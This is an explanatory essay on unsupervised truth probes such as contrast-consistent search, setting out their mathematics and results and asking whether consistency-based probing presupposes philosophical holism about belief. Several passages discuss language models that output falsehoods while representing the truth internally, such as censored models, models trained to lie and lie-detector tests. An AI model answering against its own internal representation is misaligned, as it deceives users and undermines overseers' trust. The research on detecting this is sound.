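# Logical consistency constraints in truth probes and the holism of belief

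## What is a truth probe, and what would it mean for one to presuppose holism?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the internal state of a language model that has processed it. Some researchers build truth probes to get correct answers to questions. Others want to find out which answer the model represents as correct, even if that answer is wrong, and they often describe the probe's output as the model's belief.

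Some of the best-known truth probes are found without labeling any statements as true or false. The researcher searches for a probe that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, on the grounds that truth behaves this way and few other properties do. According to an old idea in the philosophy of mind, nothing can have a single belief without having many others that mostly fit with it. This is a version of holism, the view that a belief exists, or has its content, only through its relations to many other attitudes. A method that finds "beliefs" by looking for consistency may therefore assume the network of related attitudes that a skeptic about machine belief would want to see demonstrated.

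### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer using information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

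An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record its activations, but reading the numbers doesn't reveal what they represent. Probes are one way to find out. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of testing whether some part of a network represents *cat*. A researcher trains a classifier to tell the activity that cat pictures cause from the activity that other pictures cause. To train a truth probe, the researcher uses true and false sentences instead. The probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person who is considering a claim believes it.

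Most truth probes are linear. Such a probe consists of a vector θ, as long as the activation, and a single number b. For an activation x it computes

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

where θ·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a toy picture. Suppose an activation had only two numbers in it, so that every sentence became a dot on a page. If the dots for true sentences gathered toward the head of some arrow and the dots for false ones toward its tail, the arrow would be a candidate truth direction. It would only be a candidate, because the same arrow might separate the sentences by some other property that happens to go along with truth.

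Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might represent truth internally even though its training only rewards predicting the next token. Some skeptics think this training objective rules out a truth direction, but Herrmann and Levinstein think the skeptics confuse a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans still track the truth, at least in some domains. Keeping track of which sentences are true could likewise help a model predict text. The argument is meant to show only that the hypothesis of an internal representation of truth deserves to be taken seriously.

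### With labels and without

To train a supervised probe, the researcher labels each training sentence true or false and adjusts θ and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This usually gives the most accurate probe on sentences like those in the training set, but the method has drawbacks.

The obvious problem with relying on labelled training data is that somebody has to know the answers. Chalmers points out that this is easy in an artificial domain such as the board game Othello, where a researcher can look up which squares hold black pieces, and much harder in realistic cases. But a truth probe would be most useful on questions nobody can answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe two ways around the problem: training on easy questions and hoping that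 the result carries over to hard ones, or doing without labels. When they tried both approaches on datasets built to be less tidy than the usual benchmarks, no technique performed reliably, so the argument for label-free probes rests mainly on the need for them.

A probe trained on labeled sentences may also learn to detect something other than truth, because in any set of well-settled facts the true sentences are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Levinstein and Herrmann had found a cruder version of this problem in earlier work. Other researchers had trained probes on labeled sentences without negations, and Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of this kind on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

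Another drawback of human labels, and the most important for anyone interested in belief, is that they record what humans hold true rather than what the model represents as true. Suppose a model represents "bats are birds" as true. The researcher labels the sentence false, and training pushes the probe to agree with that label. If training succeeds, the probe classifies the sentence correctly but does not reveal the model's mistake. For this reason, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, count it as an advantage of unsupervised probes that they do not assume the model's truth-values match those of human labelers.

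An unsupervised probe is trained without truth labels, so it needs another training objective. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes a contrast pair by attaching "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It then trains a probe to give each pair probabilities that sum to one, a requirement known as negation consistency, and that stay away from one half. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, after a correction for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

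Burns and colleagues were more interested in cases where a model's output differs from its internal representation than in those few points of accuracy. A model that learns to imitate human writing will learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot whose training rewards engagement may learn to produce compelling falsehoods. In one experiment, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to continue the pattern. Most models did not, but for one, UnifiedQA, output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method was meant to produce results like this, though this one comes from a single model.

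Later work supplies less contrived cases. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose developers train them to censor political topics. The models often produce falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must contain the correct information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a starker example, a model that answers YES whenever someone asks it whether a conclusion follows. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, yet a linear probe on its activations, trained on other logical forms, ranks a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. The information does reach the output stage, where the gap between the model's scores for YES and NO also ranks conclusions fairly well, at about 89%. But the score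 for YES is always higher, so the model never answers NO. A model can therefore give a wrong answer while holding usable information about the right one, though finding that information does not always take a probe.

Calling any of these outputs a lie requires saying what the model believes. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected labeled examples of lies by treating a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and checking whether the model contradicted that answer under pressure. This separates honesty, saying what one believes, from accuracy, believing what is true. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that many of the models researchers had trained to lie could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which makes earlier tests of lie detectors hard to interpret. It looked for its own test models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning.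 In both cases, researchers treat one kind of output as the model's belief and assess another against it. A probe is meant to detect belief without relying on outputs.

### Belief, credence and interpretivism

Burns and colleagues put "beliefs" in quotation marks when they described what they were searching for, but others have dropped the marks. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents CCS as a way to extract a model's "latent factual beliefs" and calls the resulting number a belief score. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more cautious and concedes that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Whether this is a significant concession depends on what a belief is.

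In the standard philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and that people are thinking about few of their beliefs at any given moment. Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One traditional way to measure a credence is through betting. Suppose a ticket is worth a dollar if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. A person who would pay up to 75 cents for it has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open.

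Herrmann and Levinstein observe that nobody can pay a language model its winnings from a bet, which is one of their reasons for looking inside the model instead. A truth probe's output resembles a credence in that it is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a statement. The formula for p(x) guarantees a number in that range, even for a probe that detects cats, so the range doesn't show that the output is a credence.

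For many philosophers, a belief is an inner representation that plays the right role in thought and action, so a probe at least examines the right sort of thing. The central thesis of interpretivism, by contrast, is that "to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing" (Curry 2020, *Interpretivism and norms*). Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls. If the best way to make sense of all this is to credit her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming, along with suitable other beliefs and desires, then she has that belief, and no further fact about the inside of her head is required. Interpretivists disagree about what makes an interpretation the best one. Donald Davidson favors the one that makes the person most intelligible as a rational agent, and Daniel Dennett the one that best predicts what the person will do. Both assume a good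 deal of rationality in whoever they interpret, and for Davidson that includes consistency among the person's attitudes.

### The charge

Put this view of belief next to a method like CCS and an objection suggests itself.

1. The method selects a direction in the model's activations because the outputs along that direction are consistent.
2. On the interpretivist view, consistency among attitudes is part of what makes a state a belief.
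3. So whatever the method returns will be consistent, because the method selected it for consistency.
4. So the consistency of what it returns is no evidence that the model has a web of beliefs.

Few dispute that CCS selects for consistency. Burns and colleagues describe it as a search for a direction that is consistent across negations, and Herrmann and Levinstein read it as using a version of coherence as its main stand-in for belief. The philosophical premise is more contentious. Herrmann and Levinstein accept a mild form of it. They require a belief-like representation to be coherent, accurate, uniform across subject matters and used by the model, but a representation can meet each requirement by degrees. They note that Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis go further and make coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all.

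The interpretivist premise that beliefs must be consistent with one another explains why someone might cite a probe's consistent scores as evidence about a model's beliefs. They could say that the model treats a statement and its negation as a believer would. Without the premise, the requirement that the two scores sum to one would be only a technical convenience. The charge is that the training procedure produced this consistency. That leaves open whether the probe's answers are correct and whether the model has beliefs.

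### Two senses of "presuppose"

The claim that such a method presupposes holism could mean that the method works only if holism is true. It could also mean that the method's results would look the same whether or not holism is true, and so can't count as evidence for or against it.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) could work on a language model whose representations do not depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical organism with one detector for some fact P and a separate detector for the combined fact P-and-Q, where the two internal states have nothing in common beyond what they are supposed to indicate. A language model could similarly have one internal state for "cats are mammals" and another for "cats are not mammals", each installed separately by training, with neither influencing the other or anything else the model represents. If both states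 lay along a single direction, CCS could find that direction and use it to answer questions. Anyone who takes the charge that CCS presupposes holism to be about dependence between representations would then have grounds to dismiss it.

The charge of blindness would still hold. Suppose a police officer asks twenty people who saw a collision whether the traffic light was red or green, picks out five whose answers match, and tells the court that five witnesses agree. The procedure doesn't depend on a theory that honest witnesses generally agree, and the five may be right about the light. But with twenty people and two possible answers, at least ten had to give the same answer, so the officer could have found five matching witnesses even if everyone had been guessing.

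In probability theory, an observation E supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that P(E | H), the probability of E if H is true, is greater than P(E | not-H), the probability of E if H is false. If the method of selecting witnesses guarantees that they agree, both probabilities are 1, so hearing that they agree should not change the court's confidence.

For the probe, E is the fact that its scores for a statement and its negation sum to about one, and H is the hypothesis that the model has a web of largely consistent beliefs. According to the charge, the researcher is in the officer's position. The comparison can be quite close, at least on the training examples. For a linear probe on activations centered around zero, the sum-to-one requirement amounts to one linear equation per contrast pair, θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations. Schouten and Bloem remark that training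 sets can easily contain fewer examples than an activation has dimensions. There are then more unknowns than equations, so some direction satisfies all the equations no matter what the model represents.

Such a probe also couldn't provide evidence against holism. An isolated belief would count against holism, meaning a state that functions as a belief but doesn't fit with anything around it. A search that rewards consistency is less likely to find such a state.

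## How does contrast-consistent search use a statement and its negation?

Contrast-consistent search combines a logical principle, negation consistency, with a conjecture about language models. Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way, so a consistent direction in activation space would probably represent truth. The method depends mostly on this conjecture, but in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions could in principle meet the training objective perfectly.

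The method also requires that a truth direction exist. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to evaluate whether a text is true, and must actually do so while processing it. They did not know exactly when both conditions hold.

### From questions to centered activations

Contrast-consistent search starts by building contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question that end in different answers. The answers can be "Yes" and "No" or any other two that exclude each other. For example, if the question is whether the movie review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, one copy ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". For a news article, the researcher offers the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, and the copies end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". The "negation" in this method is therefore often just the other option, and "negative" works as the denial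 of "positive" only because the question allows no third answer.

The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records one activation from each, usually in the last layer at the last token. That token is part of the proposed answer, and by then the model has processed the question too.

The two activations differ at least in whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No" and in whether it is true. The first difference is useless for answering questions, but it is likely to be large, and a probe that detected it would score well on consistency. The probe would give every "Yes" text a probability near one and every "No" text a probability near zero, so the probabilities in each pair would sum to about one even though the probe answered "yes" to every question.

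Burns and colleagues remove this difference by averaging. They compute the mean μ⁺ of all the "Yes" activations and the mean μ⁻ of all the "No" activations, and subtract each mean from its own group. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the original activations for one pair, the centered ones are

x⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺ and x⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose one number in the activation starts at 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and at −5 for texts ending in "No", and that truth adds 1 while falsehood subtracts 1. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No", and "Are bats birds?" gives 4 and −4. Over equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the mean is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean leaves only the contribution of truth, which is 1 and −1 for the cats pair and −1 and 1 for the bats pair.

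The example depends on equal numbers of questions with the answers "yes" and "no". If every question were like the one about cats, the means would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would leave zero everywhere. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels, even though the training itself uses none. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on unbalanced sets of solutions to math problems. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than probes trained on a balanced set, as one would expect. But probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better, which surprised them because the subtraction should have removed the same information in both cases.

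Centering removes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" endings, which makes truth easier to find, but other differences between the texts can remain even when the data is balanced. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, describe the difference between the endings as the most salient one in the pairs and warn that the next most salient may not be knowledge.

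### The two terms of the loss

The probe converts each centered activation x into a probability p(x). Training adjusts the probe's direction θ and its constant b to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. For one pair, the CCS loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency loss compares the probability of "yes" with one minus the probability of "no", which should be the same number. The confidence loss is the square of whichever probability is smaller. If the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Here are the losses for that pair and a few others:

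| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both loss terms are needed. A probe trained only on the consistency loss could score perfectly by outputting 0.5 for every text, which wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. The confidence loss penalizes that solution. If the confidence loss were used alone, the probe could output numbers near zero for every text, marking both answers as false, but the consistency loss rules that out.

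Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as a second logical requirement, the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. But this loss is lowest whenever at least one of the two answers gets a probability of zero, even if both do. That is closer to the law of non-contradiction. The consistency loss is also needed to push the other answer's probability to one.

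Rational belief does not require the confidence that the confidence loss rewards. Someone who has no idea whether a restaurant is open can coherently have a credence of 0.5 that it is and 0.5 that it isn't. Yet the CCS loss is higher for these credences than for 0.9 and 0.2, which are slightly incoherent. Burns and colleagues leave calibrating the probabilities to future work, and a probe's output of 0.85 should not be read as a credence of 0.85. When Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments, CCS was about as confident about the value judgments as about the math. The confidence loss can't be the whole explanation, because methods without one had the same problem.

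The formula also biases the outputs downward, because it rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, calculated that a probe forced to give every text the same probability would do best with 0.4, for a loss of 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in their own experiments by taking the smallest of the two probabilities and one minus each of them. With this change, a constant 0.6 does as well as a constant 0.4.

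Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to minimize the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss, so they needed no labels to choose among the runs.

### From probabilities to an answer

After training, the probe has two estimates of how likely "yes" is: p(x⁺), and one minus p(x⁻). CCS averages them:

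score for "yes" = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, so "yes" gets 0.85. Any score above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

Averaging bears on the charge that CCS produces the consistency it reports, because it makes the scores for "yes" and "no" sum to exactly one whatever the probe outputs. Computed in the same way as the score for "yes", the score for "no" is ½(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. When the two scores are added, the probabilities cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A probe that gave "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.9 would be badly inconsistent, with a total loss of about 1.6, yet its averaged scores would be 0.545 and 0.455. We therefore can't learn anything about a model from the consistency of its averaged scores, and can detect an inconsistency only from the two probabilities before averaging.

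Training can make a CCS probe consistent on the training pairs without making it consistent on new ones. The 2022 paper illustrates CCS with a histogram of averaged scores for the training pairs. When Roger made the same histogram for test pairs, it had a bump around 0.5, because the probe often scored both answers as true or both as false. The loss on test pairs was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than always outputting 0.4. Accuracy was still high, because the probe usually scored the right answer higher than the wrong one.

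The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In the table, 0.9 and 0.2 have the same loss as 0.2 and 0.9, although the first pair favors "yes" and the second favors "no". Reversing the arrow θ and the sign of b turns every p(x) into 1 − p(x). If the two probabilities for each pair sum to one, this swaps them and leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

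To report an accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the better one. They suggested that the model's treatment of conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels, but researchers still tend to use labels for this step, as Canavan and colleagues did in 2026. Choosing the better reading takes only one bit of information, but it prevents accuracy from falling below 50%. A random direction is as likely to point toward truth as away from it, so random probes would average 50% without this choice. Roger found that with it, untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets, which is a better baseline than 50% for judging how much training adds.

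### The results in 2022

The ten datasets covered sentiment, news topics, simple inference, reading comprehension and common sense. Burns and colleagues also tested a sixth model, T0, but left it out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The researchers corrected the models' own outputs for bias by shifting the threshold between the two answers until each came up half the time.

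CCS beat these outputs by an average of four points, but the difference varied by model. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5, and by 5.7 points for GPT-J, 2.2 for DeBERTa and 1.7 for UnifiedQA, but fell by 2.2 points for RoBERTa. Without T5, the average advantage would be less than two points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the outputs.

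Two other experiments give stronger evidence that CCS finds something general. In the first, a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, including some with different answer words. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. In the second, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the proposed answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end, so the model's output at the last token was unlikely to contain the answer. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

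The test with misleading prompts does not establish that UnifiedQA was imitating false answers while still representing the true ones. The added text contained absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye. It made UnifiedQA's outputs less accurate, while CCS kept its accuracy on activations from the encoder, which processes the input. But Burns and colleagues found similar behavior when the added answers were correct, and they acknowledged that the unfamiliar text might simply have disrupted the model. CCS also did worse on activations from the decoder, which produces the output, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

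Roger found a similar dependence in GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. Adding "That's right!" after the proposed answer made CCS much less accurate on the last layer. A probe trained with labels still did well there, so the information was present, but CCS did not reliably find it. CCS did better eight layers earlier.

### Using the pairs without the loss

Burns and colleagues also described a simpler method that uses the contrast pairs without the loss. For each pair, it takes the difference x⁺ − x⁻ between the centered activations. The two texts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the main thing left in the difference should relate to truth. The difference should point from false to true when the correct answer is "yes" and the opposite way when it is "no", so across many questions the differences should spread out along the truth direction.

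Principal component analysis is a standard way to find the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Here it finds the vector w of length one that maximizes the sum of (w·(x⁺ − x⁻))² over all the pairs. This vector is the top principal component. To answer a question, the researcher checks whether w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive or negative. As with CCS, the researcher needs other information to determine which sign means "yes".

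This method averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS, and did better than CCS on RoBERTa. It has no consistency loss and does not produce probabilities, but its answers still can't contradict each other, because swapping x⁺ and x⁻ reverses the sign of the result. The opposition between the two answers comes entirely from how the researcher builds the pairs and subtracts one activation from the other, so the method still assumes that the answers are opposites.

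Burns and colleagues noticed that the spread along a direction is partly arbitrary, because a network could represent something on a larger scale in one layer and compensate in the next without changing its behavior. So they tried another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, regardless of scale. Its accuracy averaged 70.2%.

### Contrast-consistent search as an eigenvalue problem

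The consistency loss has a related weakness. If activations hardly vary along a direction, a probe of limited length pointing that way gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities in every pair sum to about one. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency means little in this case. They propose looking for a direction along which the two members of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary along it overall. Their tests of the two loss terms suggested that the confidence loss helps indirectly with this by favoring directions with a lot of variation.

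Their alternative needs only a little algebra. Take a direction n of length one, and let u = n·x⁺ and v = n·x⁻ be the positions of the two activations along it. If the pair cancels perfectly, u + v = 0. To compare the size of the sum with the size of its parts, subtract one from the other:

(u + v)² − (u² + v²) = 2uv

Twice the product of the two activations' positions is strongly negative when both lie far from zero on opposite sides. Positions of 3 and −3 give −18. Positions of 0.1 and −0.1 also sum to zero but give only −0.02, and 3 and 3 give +18. The best direction has the lowest total over all the pairs.

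Finding it is an eigenvalue problem, a standard kind of problem in linear algebra with an exact solution. Put the "Yes" activations into the rows of a matrix X₊ and the "No" activations into the rows of X₋. The total for a direction n is then nᵀMn, where

M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊

An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches, shrinks or reverses without otherwise turning it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M scales it. The eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue is the best direction. Starting from the differences gives the same result, because (u − v)² − (u² + v²) is −2uv. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already built a training objective from such sums and differences, but Schouten and Bloem's version needs no step-by-step training.

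They also tried dividing instead of subtracting, using the ratio of the sum of (u + v)² to the sum of u² + v². This ratio is 0 if every pair cancels, 1 if the two positions are unrelated, and 2 if they are always equal. Pairs of 0.1 and −0.1 give the same ratio as pairs of 3 and −3, so the amount of variation along the direction no longer matters.

The same algebra shows how the principal-component method can go wrong. It maximizes the sum of (u − v)², which equals u² + v² − 2uv. Only the −2uv term measures how strongly the two activations oppose each other, while u² + v² depends on how far they are from zero. The method can therefore pick a direction with enough overall variation even if the pairs do not oppose each other along it.

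Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, using activations from a middle layer of the language model Llama 2. Both eigenvalue versions matched CCS almost exactly where it was reliable. Where its accuracy depended on the random starting point, theirs usually fell within its range. On one inference dataset, CCS got between 49% and 90%, the subtraction version 82% and the ratio version 73%. The principal-component method did well at the answer token but failed on three datasets at the period that followed it. On sentences about the locations of cities, it got 51% at the period, while both eigenvalue versions got 99%. The second principal component was 97% accurate, so the information was present, but not in the direction with the most variation.

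An exact solution also gives a list of directions, ranked by how strongly the pairs oppose each other along them. If one eigenvalue stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out. In a typical item, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the two possible effects are that they were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem looked at the most extreme items along the top direction and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, at 68%. The pairs opposed each other in both sentiment and truth, but more strongly in sentiment.

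A sentence and its explicit negation also differ in wording as well as truth, since only one contains the word "not". Schouten and Bloem studied this using sets of four sentences, which affirmed or denied that a city is in the correct or an incorrect country. Their method found three directions. The first separated true sentences from false ones, the second separated sentences by whether they would be true without any "not", and the third separated sentences with "not" from those without it.

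## Why do interpretivists hold that a belief needs a rational web of other attitudes?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite scores, because if one is true, the other is false. Interpretivists instead expect a believer to be consistent because, they argue, we can't identify any one of a person's beliefs without attributing many others to that person. These attitudes must, on their view, largely make sense together before any of them counts as a belief about anything in particular.

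Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of the argument. David Lewis and Daniel Dennett reached similar conclusions but had different ideas about what counts as evidence, which matters to anyone trying to find beliefs by looking inside a system.

### From behavior to belief

In *Mental Events*, Davidson asks why attempts to define beliefs in terms of behavior keep failing. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as being disposed to answer "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" This definition fails for someone who makes the sound without understanding English. We could add that the person must understand the question and mean to answer it, but these conditions are mental too, and Davidson thinks that however many we add, we will always need another. The definitions fail because a belief affects behavior only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A driver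 who presses the left pedal probably wants to stop, but if she believes that the left pedal is the accelerator, she probably wants to speed up.

Inferring beliefs from speech is no easier. In *Thought and talk* (1975), Davidson notes that someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these words meet that condition. A listener who concludes that the speaker believes the candle is out has already assumed those other attitudes.

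To isolate what a listener has to assume, Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a shared culture. He called this radical interpretation. As Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, the interpreter starts by working out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. People hold "2 + 2 = 4" true whatever is happening around them, but they hold "That's a rabbit" true mostly when there is a rabbit nearby. Sentences like the second give the interpreter the first evidence of what the speaker means, because whether the speaker holds them true varies with the surroundings.

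But whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose the speaker says "gip" whenever a rabbit appears. Perhaps "gip" means "rabbit" and the speaker recognizes rabbits, or perhaps it means "fish" and the speaker thinks rabbits are fish. Both hypotheses predict the same utterances. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as an apparent circle, which Davidson breaks by holding one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and uses that assumption to work out the meanings. This assumption is the principle of charity, which Davidson adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine's rule for translators.

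Charity supports interpreting "gip" as "rabbit", but only provisionally. If the speaker says he is going to catch some gip and then carries a net down to the river, the interpreter has to reconsider. Maybe "gip" means "animal" or "dinner", or maybe the speaker does have strange views about rabbits. The interpreter can settle this only by looking at more of what the speaker says and does, and each new attribution has to fit with those already made.

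Ludwig distinguishes two parts of the principle. The first, which Davidson later called correspondence, is that a speaker's beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. The second, coherence, is that the speaker's attitudes, taken together, are largely rational. The argument uses both parts and runs roughly as follows.

1. What a person says or does never depends on one belief alone, but on that belief together with other beliefs, desires and meanings.
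2. So behavior supports the attribution of a belief only as part of a whole set of attributions.
3. Many sets would fit the same behavior. An interpreter can choose among them only by assuming that the person's attitudes mostly make sense together and mostly fit the world.
4. What a person believes is what a fully informed interpreter would be right to attribute.
5. So a state that fits with nothing else is not a belief, and a creature whose supposed attitudes are wildly incoherent has none.

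The first three steps concern evidence. One could accept all three and still think of a belief as an inner state that others have trouble identifying, as doctors may have trouble identifying a virus from its symptoms. The argument is interpretivist because its fourth step rules this out. Davidson's claim is explicitly about more than evidence. In *Mental Events*, he writes that the content of an attitude "derives from its place in the pattern", and that too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about".

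### A belief that loses its content

Davidson illustrates the point with a story invented by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in an essay on animals reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). A dog chases a cat toward an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

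Davidson asked what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so these are different beliefs, and it is hard to see which one the dog has. Davidson argues that even if the dog simply believes, of that particular object, that the cat went up it, the dog must still have some way of picking out the object. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs beliefs about trees.

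Suppose a person believes that the cat went up the oak, and we remove her other beliefs a few at a time. First, she doesn't believe that oaks have leaves. That would be odd, but maybe she has only seen them in winter. If she also doesn't believe that trees grow, need soil and water, or can burn, it is doubtful that she is thinking of a tree rather than some sort of post. Suppose we also take away her beliefs that cats can climb and scratch, and that the one she saw running a moment ago must still be nearby. Little is then left to make her state a belief about a cat, even if she still stands under the oak and looks up as the dog does.

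No particular belief on this list is indispensable. Davidson says that to have the concept of a tree, a person must have many other beliefs, most of them true, but no fixed set of them. It is less clear when the original belief is gone. One could say that it first became vaguer, a belief about some tall thing and some moving thing, and disappeared only when even those descriptions no longer applied.

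Davidson also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. In his view, nobody can have beliefs without being open to surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realizes that his belief was false, so he must have the concept of a belief. Davidson thought that only communication could supply this concept, but he admitted that he didn't know how to prove it. Most philosophers disagree with him about language, according to Ludwig, and the case for a web of attitudes doesn't depend on his claim about language. Davidson declined to say whether their origin is the only thing that prevents computers from being rational.

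### What counts as evidence

Davidson's interpreter has only public behavior and its circumstances as evidence. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposed instead that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including the state and history of every particle in his body and how he would have behaved had things been different. The problem is to work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and wasn't proposing a method that anyone could use. He treated Davidson's problem, which starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, as one part of his own.

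Lewis listed six principles that a solution should satisfy, two of which matter most here. The first, his version of charity, requires Karl to believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training, including any mistakes we would have made, so Karl doesn't have to agree with us. The second, which Lewis called the rationalization principle, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In decision-theoretic terms, Karl should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.

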